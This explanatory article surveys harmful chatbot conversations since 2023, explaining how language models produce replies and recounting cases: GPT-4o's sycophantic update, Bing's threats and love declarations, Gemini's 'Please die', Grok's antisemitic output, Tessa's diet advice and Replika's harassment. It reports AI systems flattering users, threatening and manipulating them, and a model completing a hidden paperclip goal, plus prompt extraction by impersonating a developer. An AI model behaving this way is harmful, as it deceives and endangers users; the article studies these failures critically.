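# Disturbing and harmful chatbot conversations, the 2023 warnings by AI experts, and the case for regulation

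## What is a chatbot, and why do people respond to it as if it were a person?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best-known ones today, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models. These are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to act as an assistant or some other character. By early 2026, almost a billion people used general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

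Since 2023, some chatbot users have reported conversations that frightened, misled or harmed them, and relatives of some who died have gone to court. Also in 2023, leading AI researchers publicly warned of risks from AI, including human extinction. People disagree about whether the conversations have much to do with the warnings, and about what governments should do in either case. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a chatbot produces a sentence.

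### How a chatbot produces a reply

To build a chatbot, developers start with a huge collection of text, most of it from the internet. In the first stage, called pre-training, they give a neural network the beginning of a document and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. When the prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. After weeks or months of training, the network is very good at continuing text. *The persona selection model*, an explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, compares the result to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine".

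Continuing a text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the longer paper behind that explainer, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. A network that reliably predicts such sentences has learned some way of representing characters, which the researchers call personas.

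To get a chatbot out of this, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and stop it at the point where the assistant's next line should begin. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, usually by a kind of weighted lottery, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the line is complete. The user sees that line as the reply. (Newer "reasoning" models generate a stretch of intermediate working first.)

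A network that has only been pre-trained is an erratic assistant, so developers train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores reflect human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot rate every response by hand, so developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers and use it to score responses.

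The company that offers a chatbot, called the operator, puts its own instructions ahead of the conversation. These instructions, called the system prompt, can set a name, a tone, a backstory or a list of subjects to avoid, and users normally do not see them. Shrager (2024) notes in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that at each turn the software also feeds the whole conversation, including the chatbot's own earlier replies, back into the network. The stretch of text that the network can take into account is its context window. Some products also keep notes from past conversations and add them to the input.

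A chatbot's persona, the character a user meets, comes from its training, the operator's instructions and, less obviously, the conversation itself. If a user and a chatbot have spent an hour on a ghost story, for example, the chatbot will most likely continue the story.

### Why the makers cannot list the replies in advance

A chatbot's model generates its replies using weights learned from data. Nobody at the company writes the replies or the instructions for producing them by hand, and engineers cannot predict what the model will output by reading its weights.

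Developers also cannot test every case. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are then 50,000<sup>20</sup> possible messages 20 tokens long, or about 10<sup>94</sup>, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those messages are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test, and real conversations run to thousands of tokens. The lottery also means that the same input can yield different outputs. Developers can only test a sample, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in real use.

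Training a model for one purpose can also change its behavior in other areas. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models then produced statements about wanting to harm humans. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the model's whole persona: a malicious or careless character would write insecure code, so training a model to write it makes the persona more like that character.

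Marks and colleagues also collect odder cases. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 model described running code on its own MacBook. In another test, the researchers began Claude's reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. It seems unlikely that anyone trained Claude to want paperclips. The researchers had started a sentence that needed a sinister ending, and the model's training text contained one. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this theory covers, but it explains outputs like these better than a hidden script or a hidden plan does.

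Still, a chatbot's behavior isn't random. Its makers can measure how often it does something they have thought to test for, and they can make that behavior more or less likely. But they don't have a complete list of things to test for. "We can't predict every issue," OpenAI said after the episode described next.

### Why ratings can reward agreement

Sycophancy in a chatbot is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training on human ratings often makes it worse.

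People comparing two answers sometimes favour the one that shares their assumptions. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, in which raters preferred sycophantic responses to correct ones a significant share of the time. A reward model trained on such choices learns to score agreement highly, and training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers.

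*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a mathematical condition for when training increases sycophancy, which is that sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers the model already produces. Suppose a model responds 100 times to a user's mistaken claim and agrees in 30 of those responses. If six of the ten best-scoring responses agree with the claim, training towards the top scores raises the rate of agreement, even though the model started out correcting the user most of the time.

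In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, and by OpenAI's account it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, the standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. Within days it changed the system prompt as a stopgap and then restored the older version.

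*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two answers cannot separate "better" from "more agreeable". OpenAI, however, believes its main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check until the combined changes weakened that signal. If that is right, developers can contain sycophancy by scoring for other things as well. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the company was describing its own mistake. A later section covers what prolonged agreement does to a user's beliefs.

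### General assistants and companion chatbots

ChatGPT is a general assistant that people use to draft letters, write code or look things up. A companion chatbot is designed for, or capable of, a continuing human-like relationship with its user, as a friend, partner or confidant, though legal definitions vary. Both can use the same underlying technology. An operator can instruct a general model to act as a girlfriend who remembers the user's day and says she missed him.

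Companion apps have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a small share of those users show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. That alone does not establish whether the app use or the loneliness came first, since lonely people have more reason to download such an app.

Users can also turn a product sold as an assistant into a companion without anyone at the company deciding that it should become one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" to an extent it had not seen a year before.

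### ELIZA and the people who talked to it

People confided in computer programs long before modern chatbots existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program named ELIZA that held typed conversations. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* exactly how the program worked, hoping to dispel its magic.

The program scans a sentence for keywords and applies a template. Given "It seems that you hate me", it finds "you" and "me", discards the opening words, keeps whatever is between the two keywords, and prints "What makes you think I hate you?" It would treat any other word in place of "hate" the same way. If it finds no keyword, it prints a generic remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

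Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that people supplied this assumption themselves, along with the knowledge and insight they credited to the program.

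Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In a famous story, his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, began typing to it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a conversational program with understanding or feelings is now called the ELIZA effect.

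This story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. For Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), David Berry tried to trace the secretary but could not identify her by name, and he found signs that Weizenbaum had tidied up the sample conversation he published. Her request for privacy also doesn't prove that she thought the machine understood her. *The Limits of Computation* points out that ELIZA's sessions were printed on paper, rather like a diary, and people want privacy for diaries too. Weizenbaum sketched experiments that might have settled such questions, but Shrager finds that he never carried them out.

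Shrager also objects to treating the effect as a malfunction of the mind. People constantly assign meaning to what they hear and could not hold a conversation otherwise, and the illusion of being understood depends on that normal process. On this view nobody is immune, and knowing how the program works offers limited protection, since the secretary knew and was still affected.

### Tay and LaMDA

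Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay imitated the style of a 19-year-old woman and, as Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* recounts, used other people's responses to refine its model of conversation. Hostile users exploited this, which Microsoft had not foreseen. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Tay went live on a Wednesday and that by Friday Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Today's chatbots do not generally retrain themselves mid-conversation as Tay did, but users still influence their output, immediately through the context window and later through ratings.

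In the autumn of 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine began talking to LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, to test it for discriminatory or hateful speech. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning capable of feelings and experience. One of its replies described a deep fear of being turned off. Google said it had reviewed his claim and found no evidence for it and lots against it. Prater (2022) reported in *Google’s AI chatbot—sentient and similar to ‘a kid that happened to know* that the company put Lemoine on leave and later fired him. According to Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, AI researchers overwhelmingly thought he was wrong.

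Lemoine (2022), in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, explained that the transcript he published joined several sessions together, and that some of the human prompts were edited but none of LaMDA's responses were. In a more telling test, the journalist Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It replied that it did not, and that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said this was because Tiku had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it assumed she wanted a robot.

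Lemoine meant this as a defence of LaMDA, but it undermines his evidence. A system that continues text will answer as a person or as a machine depending on how it is addressed. Its statements about its own feelings are therefore poor evidence either way, though this does not prove that no chatbot could ever be conscious. Even Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the Google executives who dismissed Lemoine's claim, had written in *The Economist* that same week that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent.

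### Strange, upsetting and harmful outputs

Accounts of disturbing conversations often don't distinguish between output that is strange, output that upsets someone and output that contributes to harm. The same output can fit more than one of these descriptions, but each requires different evidence to establish.

Whether an output is strange depends on what the chatbot produced, so a reliable transcript is enough to show that the blazer and red tie were strange. Whether an output is upsetting also depends on the reader. In February 2023, Bing's chatbot declared its love for a journalist in messages that were strange and that unsettled him, but another user might have laughed. An output contributed to harm if someone suffered, for example, an injury, a lost job, a worsening illness or a death, and the chatbot's words were part of the cause, even if not the only one. Showing this requires more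 than a transcript; it also requires evidence of what the person did afterwards, what else was going on in their life, and what would probably have happened without the chatbot.

A chatbot's reply may upset a user but still help them, for example by pointing out that their business plan will lose money. A user may also see nothing odd in a harmful reply, such as one that applauds their decision to stop taking prescribed medicine, and may well give it a thumbs-up. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed its trial partly because people liked it.

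## What happened when Bing's chatbot turned on its testers in February 2023?

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and let a limited group of people try it. Within about a week it had insulted some testers, threatened others and urged a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft blamed mainly long conversations and limited them to five questions each. Others offered different explanations, and researchers have since found ways to test some of them.

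### Complaints before the launch

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot in India since late 2020 under the codename Sydney. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney "became rude" after being compared with a robot called Sofia. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), when Gupta then threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen or care. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the same thread, including the line "I am perfect and superior."

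Mollman could not confirm that these replies were genuine. But they closely resemble replies that testers elsewhere published three months later, which a hoaxer in November could not have copied.

A second user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that the customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what the chatbot was. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some.

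### The launch and the quarrel over the date

Microsoft (2023) opened the new Bing on 7 February as a limited preview with a waitlist, and planned to expand it to millions of people within weeks. In *The new Bing* (2023), a document on its safety work, Microsoft explained that before each reply the language model received the conversation, the top web search results and its hidden instructions, or system prompt. The search results mattered because they could include news stories and tweets about the chatbot itself.

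On 12 February a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet because it would be released on 16 December 2022. The user asked for the date, and Bing correctly gave it as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing said that it was actually February 2022 and that the film was ten months away.

The user said that their phone showed 2023, and Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus. Later it accused the user of wasting its time and said, "You have not been a good user," a line that people soon repeated in jokes and headlines. Bing demanded an apology and displayed a button labelled "I admit that I was wrong". In *Bing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) considered whether someone had faked the screenshots and decided they were probably real, because they fitted the other examples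 and the user's posting history looked ordinary.

The original mistake is fairly easy to explain. According to Bing's hidden instructions, which several users had gotten it to reveal, the model's knowledge ended sometime in 2021, so most of the text it had learned from was written before the film came out. The hostility is much harder to explain, because the user stayed polite throughout.

Willison collected other cases from the same days. One tester showed Bing that it could not recall their previous session, and it wrote paragraph after paragraph about being sad and scared, including "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Another tester, a student in Munich named Marvin von Hagen, had obtained Bing's hidden instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer. He then asked Bing for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing searched his name,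 found his tweets about the leaked instructions, and called him a potential threat. It replied that its rules came first, but "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

### The insults to Matt O'Brien

Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, asked the chatbot about its past mistakes. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, he described a long conversation in which Bing complained about news coverage of its errors, denied having made them and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, its replies got worse. It called him short and ugly, compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed there was evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

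At one point Bing showed O'Brien a toxic answer, then replaced it within seconds with a fun fact about a breakfast cereal mascot. Microsoft used separate programs called classifiers to flag harmful text so that the system could withhold a reply or steer the user to another subject. A classifier may have flagged the answer O'Brien saw, but only after he had read it.

When the news agency asked Bing for comment, the chatbot replied that it did not recall the conversation and that the story sounded very unlikely. Bing kept nothing between sessions, so it had no record of the earlier conversation to check. Its denial was a plausible reply for an accused party, and is not evidence of whether the conversation took place.

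O'Brien knew that the program could not think or feel, but like Weizenbaum's secretary in the ELIZA story, he still reacted to it emotionally. He said in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) that he was "deeply unsettled".

### Kevin Roose's two hours with "Sydney"

The best-known conversation was between Bing and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, on the evening of 14 February. It lasted about two hours and ran to some 10,000 words. Roose told Thompson (2023), in *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild*, that he had seen other people's strange screenshots and wanted to test the chatbot's limits.

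*How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reproduces much of the early exchange between Roose and Bing. Roose began by asking for the chatbot's codename, which Bing declined to give. He asked whether it was Sydney, and Bing replied, "How did you know that?" He asked if there were any rules it wished it could change, and it answered no. He then asked what ability it would like to have, whether it was anxious and what stressed it out.

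Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung, who held that everyone has a "shadow self", a hidden part that contains their darkest traits, and asked what Bing's was like. Bing summarised the theory from a web search and replied that it probably had no shadow self, because it was "just a chat mode". But it added that a shadow self might be the part of it that wished to change its rules. Roose asked it to tap into that feeling and to be "as unfiltered as possible".

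Bing agreed, but warned that "This is just an experiment" and not its real self. It then wrote a long run of short sentences about being tired of its rules and its users and wanting to be free, powerful and alive. Roose told it that he liked its honesty and asked it to stay in its shadow self a little longer. When asked who it would most want to be, it said a human. Later the conversation turned to stealing nuclear secrets and releasing a deadly virus.

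The last third of the conversation was about love. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*, recounts that Bing shared a secret it had supposedly told nobody, that its name was Sydney. Roose had already guessed the name near the start. Bing also declared that it loved him because he was the first person to listen to it. When Roose said he was married, Bing answered that he and his wife did not love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. Bing gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then declared its love again.

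Roose had trouble sleeping afterwards. Mollman (2023) reports in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* that he admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. His prompting explains much of the shadow-self speech, which he asked for twice, but less of the chatbot's declarations of love, which continued after he had questioned them, objected to them and changed the subject to garden tools.

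### Microsoft's explanation and the turn limits

Microsoft gave its first explanation on 15 February, in a blog post headed *The new Bing & Edge*. It had found that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. It thought most people would never run into this, because it took a lot of prompting.

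Both points have some support. Roose's conversation was very long, and he asked intimate questions well before Bing gave intimate answers. But O'Brien got defensive replies after only a handful of questions, and the threat to von Hagen seems to have come in Bing's first reply to him. That reply opened with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the hidden instructions reserved for the beginning of a conversation. Mirroring is also a poor explanation for Bing's response to Curious_Evolver, who told Bing of their good intentions and got back a list of their faults.

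Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft had begun examining GPT-4, the OpenAI model it later identified as part of Bing, in the late summer of 2022, and had run several rounds of tests in which specialists tried to make the chatbot misbehave. But users in India had already found very similar problems outside the lab and had written to Microsoft about them in forum posts. The limits of laboratory testing do not explain why nobody acted on those posts.

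Microsoft's fix, announced on Friday 17 February in a second post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. (Roose recalled an earlier cap of about 11 replies.) After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft noted that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The preview soon had a million testers by the company's count, so if each had held one conversation, 1% would have been about 10,000 conversations.

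Many testers wanted their long chats back, and Microsoft relaxed the limits in steps:

- The following week it allowed 6 turns per session and 60 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing and Edge*.
- On 24 February the daily limit rose to 100, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), and by 4 March a session could have 8 turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023).
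- Later in March came 10 turns and 120 per day, as reported in Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*, and then 15 and 150, as reported in Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.
- By 31 March users had 20 turns and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).
- On 1 June the limits reached 30 and 300, as Okemwa (2023) reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

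By June, Microsoft was allowing sessions twice as long as the ones it had blamed in February for the chatbot's behavior. In the meantime, it had stopped Bing from discussing its feelings or its rules and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative styles. It had also begun tagging the text it fed to the model, which helped the model distinguish the user's words from search results and its own earlier replies, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. Because Microsoft made so many changes, it's hard to know which of them made longer sessions workable.

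### Rival explanations

McGregor, writing for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, compared the chatbot to an actor in improvised comedy. Such actors follow a rule known as "Yes, and", which means they accept whatever premise their partner introduces and build on it. A language model does much the same with the text it is given. If a user asks it for a shadow self, it will generate one based on what people have written about shadow selves and chatbots.

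On this reading, the hidden instructions are just another part of the scene, and the conversation can outweigh them. McGregor demonstrated this by telling ChatGPT never to reply with the phrase "two bits", which it agreed to. He then typed "Shave and a haircut...", the first half of a well-known musical joke, and ChatGPT replied with the forbidden words. Bing's reaction to the name Sydney is similar. It had instructions to keep the name private, but in ordinary writing, when someone guesses a person's secret, that person asks how they knew.

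McGregor went further and held that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech could explain every reply in the transcript. That is probably true, but the theory would have fitted a calm and helpful Bing just as well, because almost any reply resembles something that somebody once wrote on the internet. It also leaves out a comparison with ChatGPT, which at the time continued text in the same way but, as O'Brien noted, was far less likely to produce insults.

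Willison suspected that the difference arose because Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. He based this on the long list of rules in the Sydney instructions, including one that asked for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". He thought Microsoft might have taken a powerful new model and just described how it should behave. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output, and that he found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed those guardrails.

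Neither of them had seen how Microsoft trained the model. The leaked instructions are weak evidence that its training was incomplete, because companies also write long instructions for thoroughly trained models. Unlike the improvisation theory alone, though, incomplete training would explain why Bing behaved so much worse than ChatGPT.

The assistant character may also have been poorly defined from the start. The writer Nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that developers train models to play an "assistant" without fully defining who that is, so the model has to fill in the gaps from its training text. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) connects this argument to persona drift, a model's tendency to move away from its intended personality as a conversation goes on. If the character is poorly defined, the model may drift with little or no pushing from the user.

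### What later research found about persona drift

Some of this research involves no human who could provoke the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes a 2024 experiment in which Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B converse with itself and measured significant drift within eight rounds. The paper also cites a finding by Baltaji and colleagues that instructions to debate made personas less stable when several models talked to one another. That finding may be relevant to the quarrel over the date, which was an argument from its fourth or fifth message onwards.

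Researchers look for drift inside a model by examining its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Activations change with every token, while the model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a technique called persona vectors. Researchers start from a plain description of a trait and collect the model's activations on two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. They average each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction in the space of activations. They can then monitor how far a model moves along that direction, or push the model along it to strengthen or suppress the trait.

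Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar idea to the assistant character as a whole. They instructed three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions as every character under five different sets of instructions, giving 1,200 responses per character. The researchers also collected responses from each model as its ordinary self. They used another model to judge which responses stayed in character, then averaged the activations for each character.

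They then looked for the directions along which the characters differed most. In all three models the main direction was almost the same, with correlations above 0.92 between models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants sat at one end of it, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at the other. The default assistant sat almost at the very edge of the sensible end. The researchers defined the "Assistant Axis" as a subtraction:

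Assistant Axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations as other characters

A response's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment. To check that the axis affects behaviour as well as describing it, Lu and colleagues altered the models' activations during text generation. Pushing the activations slightly away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity completely. Pushing further often produced what the researchers call "a mystical, theatrical speaking style", a phrase that also fairly describes how Sydney wrote about being alive.

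Next they followed the models through whole conversations. Coding, practical questions and other bounded tasks kept the models close to the assistant end. Emotional disclosures by the user and demands that the model reflect on its own workings reliably moved them away from it. In one test, Llama gradually drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress, until it was encouraging suicidal thoughts. When the researchers held the activations within their normal range, a method they call activation capping, harmful and bizarre responses became less frequent, and the models' abilities did not decline.

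None of these models was Bing's, and the conversations were with simulated users, not the million real ones in Bing's preview. The directions that separate characters also explained only about 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so most of that variation came from something else. But the results closely match what happened in February 2023. Apart from the quarrel over the date, every exchange described above was about the chatbot itself, including its rules, its memory, its mistakes and how it compared with another robot. This is partly a selection effect, because people testing a chatbot's limits tend to ask about the chatbot, and they are also the people who publish the transcripts.

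Given these results, the improvisation theory and the unstable persona seem to describe the same process. A model can play many characters, its later training makes one of them the default, and the conversation can bring out another. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main direction in a version of Gemma before any assistant training, which suggests that the characters come from the text the model first learned from. Unfinished training may well have left Bing's default character weaker than ChatGPT's, but it can't be the full explanation, because all three models that drifted had been through full assistant training.

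If the subject of a conversation matters as much as its length, Microsoft's five-turn limit would have prevented most of Roose's conversation but not the reply to von Hagen's opening question. Having Bing refuse to discuss its feelings or its rules was cruder but probably addressed the cause more directly. That refusal only covers questions about the chatbot, though, and users in distress also caused drift. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever someone was upset would create a different problem.

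## What other kinds of disturbing exchange have been reported?

Most of Bing's testers asked it about itself, and some were trying to provoke it. Other people have had disturbing exchanges while doing homework, looking for companionship or asking about an illness. Their reports fall into seven kinds: unprovoked abuse, extremist output, dangerous advice, unwanted sexual messages, distress when a company changed or withdrew a chatbot, pressure not to leave, and encouragement of a violent plan. Later sections cover conversations that preceded a death or drew someone into a delusion.

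### Abuse out of nowhere

On 13 November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the problems of older adults. According to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*, he asked about earning an income after retirement and later asked Gemini to verify a fact. Gemini replied with a message "for you, human" that called him "a waste of time and resources" and "a burden on society", and ended with "Please die. Please."

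Reddy had used Gemini several times before without trouble, the journalist Walter Murphy reported. This time, his sister was sitting beside him. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, she worried about what the same words might do to someone alone and already considering self-harm.

Google called the reply one of the "non-sensical" responses that large language models sometimes give. It said the reply broke its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones, but it gave no technical cause.

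"Non-sensical" is an odd description, because the message is grammatical, consistent in tone and clearly addressed to a person. The random sampling of tokens may have produced an unlikely opening, such as "This is for you, human", which the model then continued in the voice of a hostile machine, a stock character in fiction. The subject may also have contributed, since people use the phrase "burden on society" when they write about ageing. Both explanations are guesses that the transcript alone can't confirm.

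### Extremist output after a change of instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and drew attention to the surname Steinberg on an X account it had tagged. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, Grok named Hitler.

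Users provoked some of these exchanges. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and Musk complained that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Grok made some of its Nazi references without such prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

NPR traced the behaviour to a line that xAI had added to the system prompt the weekend before, instructing Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on Tuesday, 8 July. That Friday, the company blamed different lines, saying that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and a third was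 to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

xAI said it had found these lines through ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. According to the company, the lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its other values and repeat whatever leanings it found in a thread, including hate speech. The timing also fits, because the trouble came to a head inside the 16-hour window and not on the Sunday when the "politically incorrect" line arrived. Still, the tests were xAI's own, and the two sets of instructions pushed Grok in much the same direction, so the newer line may have contributed. PBS quotes an expert, Mahadevan, who warned that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

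None of the reported instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler, so that material had to come from the posts Grok was answering or from its training text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that training text is unfiltered at first. xAI suspended Grok's replies, removed the old instructions, apologised and published the new system prompt. It had also published the prompt in May, after Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed that incident on an unauthorised change to the instructions.

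### Dangerous advice from a helpline's chatbot

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing its helpline after more than 20 years and promoting a chatbot named Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It offered resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it told her how much weight she could lose each week and set a daily calorie limit.

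In WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Maxwell said that the advice might sound harmless to most people, but that focusing on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. NEDA took down the chatbot, Tessa, on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots. Gizmodo reported that a psychologist, Alexis Conason, had received the same kind of advice.

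The researchers who built Tessa had tried to prevent this. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead the team, said they thought AI wasn't ready for these patients, so they limited Tessa to prewritten replies. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA for free, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would have refused.

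Prewritten replies may not have been entirely safe either. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, showed NEDA a conversation in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Rauws said this came from the prewritten text, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If Rauws is right, somebody could at least find the sentence and delete it.

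It's unclear whether Tessa made any patient worse. Gizmodo reported that the chatbot had 2,500 users and that outsiders couldn't tell how many of them had received the diet advice. The people known to have received it were professionals trying out the chatbot, although Maxwell had also experienced the illness herself.

### Unwanted sexual messages

Replika, a companion chatbot app, had more than 10 million registered users as of October 2024. Some users wanted a friend but received sexual advances. To study complaints about this, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 reviews posted on Google's app store between 2017 and 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and used software to keep the negative ones, which left 35,105. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then picked out 1,040 that seemed to be complaints of sexual harassment. The researchers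 read all of these and rejected 240 as false alarms.

In 177 of the remaining 800 reviews, users complained that Replika persisted in its behaviour, often after they had said "no" or "stop". Another 85 described safety settings that failed. One user had chosen the "brother" relationship to stop the flirting, but the chatbot still flirted. In 106 reviews, users said the chatbot had sent or requested unwanted photos, and 21 reviewers said they were minors.

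In 93 reviews, users said Replika would start a romantic or sexual conversation and then ask them to pay for a subscription to continue, which they saw as a sales tactic. One reviewer said that in the seventh message, Replika offered blurred lingerie pictures because it "missed" the reviewer.

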